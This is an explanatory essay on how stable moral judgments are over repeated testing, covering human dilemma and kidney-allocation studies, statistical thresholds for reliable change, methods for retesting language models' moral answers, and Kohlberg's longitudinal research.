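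Comparisons with questionnaires have the same problem. Two studies gave people the Moral Foundations Questionnaire twice, about a month apart. Across the five foundations, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take these figures as some evidence that responses to sacrificial dilemmas are not unusually unstable. But each foundation score averages responses to several statements, which reduces noise, so a single dilemma with a similar correlation may be more stable than a single questionnaire item.

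Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski reported higher correlations, 0.81 and 0.84 over one month. They used the CNI model, which separates three influences on an answer that ordinary sacrificial dilemmas mix together. Gawronski, Ng and Dale explain in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments* that in the trolley case, the choice that saves more people also breaks a rule against killing and is the only one that requires action. Someone who refuses to divert the trolley may care little about how many people die, care a great deal about the rule, or simply prefer not to intervene.

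To separate these influences, researchers write each dilemma in four versions, varying whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act and whether the benefits of acting are greater or smaller than the costs. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of the model, describes how the estimates follow from these variations. Sensitivity to consequences (C) is how much a person's answers depend on whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Sensitivity to norms (N) is how much they depend on whether the norm forbids or requires the act. A general preference for inaction (I) appears as a tendency to choose "don't act" in all four versions.

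The model treats these as probabilities. With probability C, a person answers according to the consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, they follow the norm. If neither decides the matter, they choose inaction with probability I. In a trolley-type case, where the norm forbids the act but its benefits are greater, the probability of accepting the sacrifice is therefore

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

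A person with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6 accepts the sacrifice with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.47. If they are more reluctant to act at the retest, so that I rises to 0.8, the probability falls to 0.38. On an ordinary test they would seem to have become less utilitarian, although their sensitivity to consequences (C) and to norms (N) has not changed.

Gawronski and colleagues describe two experiments in which people judged dilemmas while doing another mentally demanding task. The distraction increased their preference for inaction but did not affect the other two parameters. A tired participant in a second wave might respond the same way. But separating the parameters requires assuming that each has the same value in all four versions of a dilemma, and some experiments have cast doubt on that.

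The higher one-month correlations are not evidence that people are steadier over a month than over a week, because the model needs many answers from each person, and with that many answers a good deal of noise cancels out. According to Ni and colleagues, its original set contained 24 dilemmas, and researchers later expanded it to 48 to make it more suitable for studying differences between individuals.

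### How large a change has to be

A test-retest correlation describes a whole group. To judge whether one person has changed, a researcher converts it into points on the scale. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's observed score and the score they would average over many repetitions:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r),

where SD is the standard deviation of scores in the group and r is the test-retest correlation. A change is the difference between two scores that both contain error, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold that chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time, provided that errors follow a normal distribution:

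reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement.

For the dilemma ratings, r = 0.66. If the standard deviation is 2 points on the seven-point scale, the standard error of measurement is 2 × √0.34 = 1.17 points. The standard error of a change is then 1.65 points, and the threshold is about 3.2. Since ratings are whole numbers, a person has to move at least four points, for instance from 2 to 6, before a researcher can be reasonably confident that the change is more than noise. The average rating change in the week-apart study, 1.9 points, is well below the threshold. The average reversal is only slightly above it, and a move of just two points, from 3 to 5, counts as a reversal.

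The same calculation applies to the five invented people in the first section, whose two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. Their scores have a standard deviation of 15.8, which gives a threshold of 19.6 points. Four of the five moved ten points, so none of them changed reliably.

When many people take a test twice, some of their ratings will change enough by chance to exceed the threshold. The week-apart study had 288 × 6 = 1,728 pairs of ratings, so about 86 would do so even if nobody's view had changed. A researcher who picks out the largest changes and then looks for explanations will find them even for some that are only noise.

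Averages have much lower thresholds. If a person's score is their mean rating across all six dilemmas and the errors are independent, the threshold falls from 3.2 to 3.2 ÷ √6 = 1.3 points. For the mean rating of 288 people on one dilemma, it is about 0.2 points. A study can therefore be precise enough to detect a small shift in a group but not to identify which members shifted.

The formula treats all variation over the retest interval as error. If some people changed their minds during that week, which is consistent with the slope of −0.39, the threshold is too high. For the same reason, a study of development over years should calculate r from a retest after a few weeks, not from the full period.

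Errors may not be independent either, since earlier answers can influence later ones. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) gave 179 people a bridge dilemma repeatedly, raising and then lowering the number of lives saved. Most stayed consistent, but 24.6% either switched at some number or showed hysteresis, meaning their answer at a given number depended on their earlier answers. A test that asks similar questions in a row may therefore make people look more or less stable than they would on separate days.

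### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two measurements are not enough to distinguish a person who wavers constantly from one who changed their mind once. Studies of kidney allocation have used up to ten sessions per person. They were done partly because developers who want an AI system to reflect people's moral priorities usually ask people for their choices once and train a model on them. This works well only if people would make the same choices again.

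*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and the number of people who depended on them. The study had ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that participants would not recognise the pairs.

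Response stability is the share of presentations of a pair on which a person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who chooses Patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, stability was above 99% on the pairs intended to be easy and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

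Response stability has a floor that is easy to overlook. With two options, the most frequent answer always accounts for at least half of the total, and chance usually pushes one option above half. Someone who answers at random ten times will on average score about 0.62, not 0.5. The floor also depends on the number of presentations:

| Presentations | Average stability of random answers |
|---|---|
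| 2 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.59 |

A person who attends fewer sessions will look slightly more stable than an equally changeable person who attends them all. Researchers should either compare people only over the same number of presentations or subtract the score that random answers would produce.

A person with an instability of 14% gives their usual answer 86% of the time, so two randomly chosen answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%, rather than 14%. After accounting for the wide variation between people in the kidney study, two answers from the same person to a controversial pair differed about 20% of the time. That is a little higher than the 14% of dilemma judgments that crossed the midpoint after a week, although yes-or-no choices don't allow "neither" as an answer.

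Carelessness does not seem to have caused the instability. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window before it became final, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the controversial pairs, they took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice than answers that matched it (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair, for example).

The difficulty of the choice explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, and calculated a priority score for each patient. On controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close together (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). This complicates training an AI system, because close calls carry the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other,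 but a single answer is least reliable in those cases.

### Have people changed how they decide?

Repeated pairs show whether an answer changes, but not whether the person has started to weigh the features differently. To measure that change, researchers fit one statistical model to all of a person's choices in one session and another to their choices in a later session, then compare the two models' predictions on a large set of new pairs. The person's model stability is the degree to which those predictions agree.

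In the larger 2024 study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Participants therefore resembled their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. But a model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise. To allow for this, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models of those participants agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, so more than half of the apparent instability came from the method.

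They took the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people change how they decide. That conclusion goes too far, because the simulated participants never answered randomly. A real person with fixed priorities who wavers over close calls would also produce models that disagree more. A fairer comparison would add as much randomness to the simulated choices as the repeated pairs showed in the real ones.

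Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with a larger sample, eight patient features and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover only the 404 who completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. If the people who kept coming back were more careful than those who left, the study will have underestimated instability.

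Each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so a participant saw it between six and ten times. On average, 6–20% of answers differed from a person's usual choice, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

The 2025 study also corrected model stability for chance agreement:

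model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). This decline is better evidence of real change than low agreement alone, because noise of a constant size would lower agreement equally whether sessions were two days apart or eight. But the effect is small, and the data cover little more than a week.

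Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures and looked for a typical pattern in each group:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
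| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

The narrowing in the first two groups is the most interesting result, since noise alone would not make people steadily simplify their decisions across sessions. The finding for the last group is weaker. The researchers selected these people partly because their models disagreed, so changing weights were to be expected, and the measure of change was a running total that can only rise from one session to the next.

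The researchers trained AI models on each person's choices, and the models predicted unstable people less accurately. A neural network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 14% of the time without any pattern, even a perfect model will be wrong 14% of the time. But for the unstable group, errors also increased with time since training in three of four comparisons, which suggests that these people's priorities were changing as well as their answers.

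### Which answer should an AI system follow?

If a person chooses Patient A in one session and Patient B in another, a developer has to decide which choice the system should learn. Keswani and colleagues argue that the system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or lapses of attention. This principle is hard to apply because either kind of change can produce the same pattern of choices.

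The people who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case the system should follow their earlier, fuller judgments. Or they may have worked out over several hundred choices what they really cared about, in which case the later judgments are better. Researchers could test the two explanations by retesting people after a long break. If fatigue was the cause, rested participants should go back to considering more features.

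Existing training methods tend to assume in advance whether inconsistent choices reflect a change of mind or noise. Some give more weight to recent choices, which makes sense if people are learning what they value. Others filter out inconsistent choices as noise, which makes sense if people's values are fixed. A developer who picks the wrong method will either mistake random variation for a change of mind or hold people to views they have given up.

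People may also change their answers because they are indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who considers two patients equally deserving may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without any change in outlook. This is a consistent strategy, and neither answer is a mistake. But the researchers also note that the patients themselves care about the outcome, and they object to allocating a scarce organ on a whim. Recording a near-tie would reflect the person's view more faithfully than training the system on their latest answer.

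Pooling many people's answers reduces individual noise but does not eliminate it. On one controversial pair, participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time, while individuals departed from their own usual choice about 14% of the time. That majority is too narrow to treat as the group's settled view. Pooling can also hide minority views, and it defeats the purpose of a tool meant to reflect one doctor's judgment.

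This also matters to philosophers, who often test moral theories against judgments about particular cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, and that without an independent reason to favour one, we have no grounds for trusting either. On that view, it would be arbitrary to align a system with the latest answer just because it is the latest. Defenders of case judgments can reply that the 46% of participants who never reversed a judgment were stable enough, or that professional philosophers, whom the study did not test, might do better.

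Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which changes are legitimate, and should also ask people for their reasons. In their own study, however, participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the ratings matched people's choices least well among those whose answers were most stable. These people based their choices on a few features but reported that more had mattered. Explanations may still help to identify a considered change, particularly if people give them at the time of each choice, but researchers would need to check them against later choices.

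## Repeating a moral test on the same AI model

Unlike a person, an AI model with fixed weights and no memory carries nothing over from an earlier sitting, so a tester can ask it about the Heinz dilemma a hundred times in an afternoon. Any differences in its answers come from how the system generates text or from the test itself. As with people, testers need to measure these differences before they can interpret a change in a later wave of testing.

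### Random sampling

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is. At temperature 1, the software draws each word according to the probabilities the model assigns. Lower settings favour the most likely words more strongly, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely word.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises testers to repeat their questions even at that setting, because small rounding differences can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. It also warns that cached responses from a provider can make a model look more consistent than it is. Temperature 0 hides how close a decision was, since a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both answer "yes" nearly every time.

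Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, first measured how much a model's verdicts vary by chance. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was to blame. Four models each judged every post three times at temperature 0.4, choosing among five verdicts such as "narrator at fault" or "no one at fault". Depending on the model, the three verdicts differed on 4–13% of posts.

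For 200 of the posts they collected 15 runs per model and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log p ÷ log K,

where p is the share of runs that gave a particular verdict and K is the number of possible verdicts, here five. The result is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. If 14 of 15 runs agree, it is 0.15. If 12 agree and the other three share a different verdict, it is 0.31. The averages ranged from 0.04 for GPT-4.1 to 0.16 for DeepSeek V3, so testers should measure chance variation separately for each model.

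Runs collected within an hour may also miss changes in the provider's systems that occur over longer periods. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) counts the date a model answered, along with its version and request settings, as part of the system being measured.

### Wording and the order of options

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then had another AI model edit the posts without changing the conflict. Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%.

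Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the range of chance. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the original post had three runs, any of which could disagree with the others, while the edited post had one run, which was compared with the majority verdict of those three. By chance alone, a single new run would differ from the majority only about one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs differ among themselves, or on roughly 1–9% of posts, depending on the model. Surface edits may therefore have had a small effect. A fourth run of the original text, compared with the same majority verdict, would be a fairer baseline.

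The effect of retelling is clearly larger than chance, but it is not necessarily an error. A reader might reasonably be more sceptical of someone's defence of their own conduct than of a neutral account. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which changes should not affect a verdict. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that the order and wording of scenarios affect human moral judgments too.

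The order of the options can make a model appear to have a moral preference that it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model read two cases and replied "Case 1" or "Case 2". In the original data, the option that spared the larger group appeared as Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving more lives. A similar imbalance would also make it seem to prefer pets to humans.

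Oh and Demberg generated balanced data and gave four models 16 versions of each prompt, varying the labels, order, punctuation and phrasing. Mistral 7B changed its choice in 10% of scenarios when the labels swapped places and in 78% when the cases swapped places. The researchers attribute this to a preference for one label, but a preference for one position fits better, because a model that followed a label would also have changed its choice when the labels moved.

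The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed 19.8% of its choices when "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2". It gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of scenarios. Even a model whose answers are far from random can score this low. If it gave its usual answer 88% of the time, independently on each version, it would give that answer to all 16 in only 0.88¹⁶ = 13% of scenarios.

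Oh and Demberg also included a control in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly nearly every time on most versions, so it could follow the instructions. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The evidence for this is strong for the small models, which often followed labels or positions regardless of content. It is weaker for the 70B model, which was fairly consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.6, so all of their flip rates include some chance variation.

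Testers usually correct for the order of the options by presenting both orders equally often and averaging the results. Suppose a model accepts a sacrifice in 90% of runs when that option comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The average is 70%, and the effect of order is 40 percentage points. Testers should report both numbers, because a later change in the effect of order could otherwise look like a change in moral judgment.

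### Answer format and instructions

A model that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question may be endorsing the act, favouring the word "yes", or picking whichever option comes first. Huang separated these influences by independently varying the question ("approve" or "oppose"), the order of the options and their labels. The study used 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million runs. Each effect could range from −1 to 1.

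Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended thinking, had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91. It tended to answer "no" whether the question was about approving or opposing. Most of this bias came from the word itself (−0.70) and the rest from its position (−0.21). GPT-5.6-Luna had an apparent bias of only −0.08 on the same check, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whatever the question proposed. Counterbalancing the words and their order would not have revealed this preference.

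Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had a second model classify it. The results agreed well with separate numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation 0.87), so free-text answers are a good check on forced choices.

Models' answers also depend on the options they are given. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and offered a third option. Models chose the third option in 79% of runs when it was labelled "decide randomly" but in 59% when it was labelled "decline to choose". In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 12 models could choose either side of a dilemma, a compromise or a reframed solution. All 12 chose a compromise or reframed solution more often when the instructions emphasised resolving the conflict than when they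 were neutral.

Even moving the same instructions can change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva placed the instructions in the system prompt in one condition and asked for an explanation before the verdict in another. The structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. Verdicts on ordinary cases are probably more stable than this, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, including the unstable "no one at fault" cases. The result is still a good reason to keep every character of the system prompt the same in every wave.

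Repeated tests should also hold the thinking setting constant. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, turning on extended thinking made models assign patients more responsibility for their illness, even though the weights were the same.

### Variation in the judge model

When a judge model scores open-ended answers, its own inconsistency adds to the variation, by an amount that depends on what it has to decide. In Huang's study, judges only had to identify which course of action an answer had chosen, and judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both classified. Sorting free-form advice into Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's five verdicts is harder. Two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of a sample deliberately chosen to include many ambiguous cases.

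*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges that assigned answers to Kohlberg's stages. Their average scores were 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47. These similar averages suggest that the judges were about equally lenient overall, but they could still have assigned different stages to the same answer.

Testers can measure how much the judge adds to the variation in scores by saving the answers and scoring them again. Suppose scores for 50 answers to one dilemma have a variance of 25, and repeated scores of the same saved answer have a variance of 9. If the two sources of variance are independent, differences between the answers account for 25 − 9 = 16, a standard deviation of 4 points instead of the 5 observed. Averaging three scores per answer would cut the judge's variance from 9 to 3.

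### Six chatbots, five times in five hours

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, 2026), Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave six consumer chatbots the same moral test five times within five hours. The test had 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing, each written to violate one moral foundation. The chatbots rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale and gave a one-sentence reason. The researchers shuffled the descriptions each time and collected 2,700 ratings in all.

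The measure of stability was an intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from lasting differences between the vignettes. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. About half of the variation in a single round of Gemini's ratings was therefore inconsistency between rounds.

The study also reports Cronbach's alpha values of 0.84 to 0.94, which are higher than the ICCs but contain the same information. Alpha measures the reliability of the average of all five rounds, and the Spearman–Brown formula calculates it from the ICC. For GPT-4, 5 × 0.767 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.767) = 0.94. The ICC is the relevant figure for someone who plans to test a chatbot once, because it measures the reliability of a single round.

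Stability also varied by topic. GPT-4's ICC was 0.84 for violations of sanctity but 0.40 for violations of authority, and Gemini's was only 0.05 for loyalty. As with the organ dilemma in the week-apart study, a low ICC does not always mean erratic answers, because it can also arise when ratings hardly differ between vignettes.

Oliver and colleagues describe the moral profiles as mostly stable, which is a fair description of results from a single afternoon. However, the design can't separate chance variation from order effects, because each round used a new order and the chatbot's earlier answers in that round stayed in its context. The opening prompt also told the chatbots that their responses should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made the responses more consistent. The paper gives the temperature as 0, but the researchers used public web interfaces, which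 generally don't let users set it.

### Can a model be too consistent?

It is a good sign for a test when repeated runs of one dilemma give similar results. Different dilemmas may call for different reasoning, so agreement between them is harder to interpret.

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz, the trolley case and a broken promise. The judge placed 86% of the answers in Kohlberg's top two stages. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley case, and the ICC across dilemmas was above 0.90. The researchers interpret this consistency as rigidity. They think training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners whatever the problem, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

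The argument has some force, since a scoring system that gave every essay 5.5 out of 6 would be consistent but uninformative. Kasat and colleagues cite research in which people reason at different stages depending on the dilemma. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) likewise describes human judgment as sensitive to features such as the relationship between the people involved. A model that appealed to universal rights in every case, even a trivial broken promise, would lack this sensitivity.

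The ICC is weak evidence for rigidity, though. The main text describes it as a figure for each model, but according to the appendix, the calculation treated the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters. A high value therefore means that the models kept their relative positions from one dilemma to the next. It would be just as high if every model had dropped two stages on the stolen-food case. The small gap between the dilemma averages is better evidence, but most answers were near the top of the scale, so the averages had little room to differ.

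A more favourable reading is that the models apply stable principles. Kohlberg expected a person to reason at the same stage across dilemmas with different content. A stage describes only the kind of reason someone gives, so an answer about a patient's right to the truth and one about a starving family's right to food can both be at stage 5.

Hosseini and colleagues' results give this reading some support. Models rated a patient's responsibility for kidney failure at 5.1 out of 7 when the patient had known the risks of a harmful habit, but at 2.1 when the patient could not have known. Whether the habit was smoking, drinking or drug use, which plausibly doesn't matter, made almost no difference. These are ratings of responsibility, not Kohlberg stages, so they don't refute Kasat and colleagues, but they show that a model can be consistent and still respond to a fact that plausibly matters.

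Testers can distinguish the two readings by changing relevant and irrelevant facts one at a time, as with the lie about the surprise party. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) draws a related distinction between its measures, treating reversals caused by option order as a matter of consistency and resistance to a user's one-sided framing as a matter of validity.

### Why a cleared conversation is not a participant

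Hosseini and colleagues treated each conversation as one study participant so that they could compare models with people. They cleared the history after every session and ran ten sessions per condition at temperature 1, for 19 combinations of model and thinking setting.

When a person returns for a second session, they bring whatever they learned or decided in the first, so the order of the sessions is part of the data. An AI model carries nothing over between cleared conversations, so a researcher could shuffle the session numbers without losing any information. Ten sessions can therefore show how much a model's answers vary, but not whether the model has changed.

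Ten sessions with one model differ only by chance, while ten people differ in lasting ways, so the sessions are not equivalent to ten people. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common rating in 63–84% of sessions. If researchers counted every session as an independent person, they could make almost any small difference between models and humans statistically significant by running more sessions. To avoid this problem, Hosseini and colleagues based their main comparisons on averages for each configuration.

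Results also depend on whether questions share a conversation. Models chose to allocate the kidney randomly in 83% of cases when each conversation contained several scenarios, but in only 64% when the researchers asked every question in a fresh conversation. Earlier answers in a shared conversation had presumably influenced later ones.

### How many runs, and how many dilemmas

Suppose a model says "yes" to one dilemma in 80% of runs, and a tester wants to be able to detect a fall to 60% in the next wave. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Since run 7 in one wave has no special connection to run 7 in the next, the tester compares two independent percentages. The number of runs needed per wave is

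n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)²

= (1.270 + 0.532)² ÷ 0.04 = 81.2,

which rounds up to 82. The 0.7 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take 294 runs per wave. With only ten runs per wave, the tester would miss the larger fall more than four times out of five.

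Eighty-two runs are enough to draw a conclusion about that one dilemma. They can't show whether the model has changed on moral questions in general, because it may have changed on this dilemma and not on others. Suppose the true change varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the "yes" rates are around 70%. The standard error of the average change is then

√(0.15² ÷ D + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (D × n)),

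where D is the number of dilemmas and n is the number of runs per dilemma in each wave.

| Dilemmas | Runs per dilemma | Total runs per wave | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 480 | 6.8 points |
| 6 | 800 | 4,800 | 6.2 points |
| 60 | 8 | 480 | 3.5 points |

Ten times as many runs barely reduce the error, because they shrink only the second term. Ten times as many dilemmas cut it almost in half without requiring more runs. Huang therefore based the study's confidence intervals on the dilemmas, at most 18 per comparison, rather than on the 1.35 million runs. The new dilemmas do have to be different, because sixty variations on the trolley case would still mostly measure how a model responds to trolley cases.

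### A baseline procedure

Cost is rarely an obstacle. The experiment in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) involved 3,000 calls to five models and took about an hour and $30. The same number of calls would cover 30 dilemmas in two orders with 50 runs each, although long answers and expensive models cost more. A reasonable baseline has these steps:

1. Fix and record the configuration, including the temperature and thinking setting, with memory and tools off. Check that the provider is not returning stored answers.
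2. Choose at least 30 varied dilemmas. Add some questions with obvious answers, to check that the model follows the instructions, and some pairs that differ in one morally relevant fact.
3. Write each dilemma with the options in both orders and with at least two sets of labels. Ask for a free-text decision on a sample.
4. Run every version at least ten times in fresh conversations, spread over several days. For any dilemma that matters individually, calculate the number of runs as above.
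5. Save the complete answers, including refusals. If a judge model scores them, have it score a sample twice and have a second judge score the same sample.
6. Report the "yes" rate for each dilemma, the variation between identical runs, and the separate effects of order, labels and judge.
7. Before the next wave, decide how large a change has to be to count. With 82 runs per wave and a true rate that stays at 80%, chance will produce a difference of more than about 12 points only 5% of the time. Across 30 dilemmas, that still means one or two false alarms per wave, so repeat the test on any dilemma that crosses the threshold before reporting a change.

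## Following people's moral reasoning for years

Repeating a test takes far longer with people than with an AI model. To learn whether people reason differently about right and wrong at thirty than at ten, researchers have to find and question the same people again and again. Kohlberg's study ran for twenty years, another panel for eleven, and studies of students typically last about as long as a degree. During that time, some participants leave, the rest get used to the questions, and the society around them changes. The researchers may also change their minds about how to score the answers, as Kohlberg did.

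### Kohlberg's twenty-year study

Kohlberg began in the 1950s with 72 boys from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. Interviewers questioned them again every three or four years. As Crain (1985) explains in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, Kohlberg predicted that people move through his stages in a fixed order, never skipping one or going back, though they may stop at any stage. Testing this prediction required repeated interviews with the same boys.

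The first results contradicted the prediction. In 1969, Kohlberg and Kramer reported that 20% of their middle-class participants scored lower in their second or third year of college than at the end of high school. Some of the drops were large, including one from stage 5 to stage 2 that the German psychologist Georg Lind mentions in *Moralische Bildung versus moralische Reifung* ("moral education versus moral maturation"). Holstein's 1973 study, which also retested teenagers at three-year intervals, found regressions too, and both studies included people who might have skipped a stage.

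At first Kohlberg defended both the theory and the scores. He and Kramer suggested that the students were going through an identity crisis, in which young people try out unconventional ideas for a while, and that the regression was temporary. Lind objects that an identity crisis can happen at any age, so this explanation fits any result.

Kohlberg later blamed his first scoring manual, from 1958, which relied too heavily on what people said and not enough on the reasoning behind it. Someone who says that Heinz's wife has a right to life may have worked out what any good society should protect, which is stage 5, or may be repeating what their church teaches, which is stage 4. The new manual required clearer evidence of the reasoning before a scorer could assign a high stage. Kohlberg also stopped scoring stage 6, because he and others had found nobody who consistently reasoned at that stage.

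Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and Lieberman published the rescored results in 1983 in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment*. They developed the manual using interviews with seven boys and tested the predicted sequence on 51 others, each of whom had returned at least twice. None of the 51 skipped a stage. According to Crain, about 6%, or roughly three boys, showed signs of regressing. The rest stayed at the same stage or moved up. Participants reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas.

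The rescoring also made development look much slower. Stage 4 had been dominant by age 16 under the earlier scoring, but under the new manual it did not become dominant until the participants were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties and stayed rare. Macmillan's textbook graph of the data, *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, shows stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rising and then falling, and stage 4 rising throughout.

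Colby and colleagues compared the remaining regressions with the results of a short retest to find out whether they were measurement error. Lind reports that downward moves over three or four years were clearly rarer than changes within a month. Measurement error could therefore account for all the downward moves. But the comparison does not rule out real regression, because most participants were moving up, and growth hides both errors and small real losses. Interviews four years apart would also miss a student who fell back at 19 and recovered by 21, the kind of temporary regression Kohlberg had originally proposed.

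### Correcting an error or protecting a theory

In *Moral Development in Late Adolescence and Adulthood*, Murphy and Gilligan (1980) used a revised scoring manual and still found that a significant share of the students they followed into adulthood regressed on Kohlberg's scale. They argued that these people had learned that real moral problems depend on context and had lost confidence in absolute principles. When they rescored the same interviews by a standard that valued this change, the people who had seemed to regress had progressed.

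Researchers have good reason to be suspicious when someone revises a test after getting unwelcome results. Kohlberg gave them more reason in 1976 when, according to Lind, he proposed that scorers assign people to stages in a way that satisfied the criterion of sequential development. If scorers did that, no interview could contradict the sequence, and finding the sequence would prove nothing. In 1973 Kohlberg had set a much stricter standard, writing that a single reversal would refute the theory unless it was clearly a measurement error.

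The 1983 study improved on the 1976 proposal in two ways. Kohlberg was dissatisfied with the first manual before the regressions appeared, so he had an independent reason to revise it. The researchers also tested the revised manual on people whose interviews had not shaped it, so the prediction could still fail. However, the 51 boys were not an entirely new sample, because they belonged to the group whose regressions had prompted the revision, and the researchers knew which kinds of answers caused problems. New participants provide a better test. Crain mentions four other longitudinal studies with similar results, although two of them found more regression, up to 15%.

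A stricter manual also reduces measured regression by making high scores harder to get. Suppose a student scores at stage 5 at age 18 and stage 4 at age 20. If the new manual demands more for stage 5, she may score at stage 4 both times, and the fall disappears. The new manual has corrected an error if the first score was too high, but hidden a loss if she did reason better at 18. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the scores alone.

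Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) tested the order of Kohlberg's stages without relying on the manual's scoring of interviews. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, they had 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sort statements typical of the different stages by moral sophistication. The students' order matched Kohlberg's. This supports the claim that higher stages seem more sophisticated to people, but it does not rule out regression, because a person can recognise a better argument and still stop using it.

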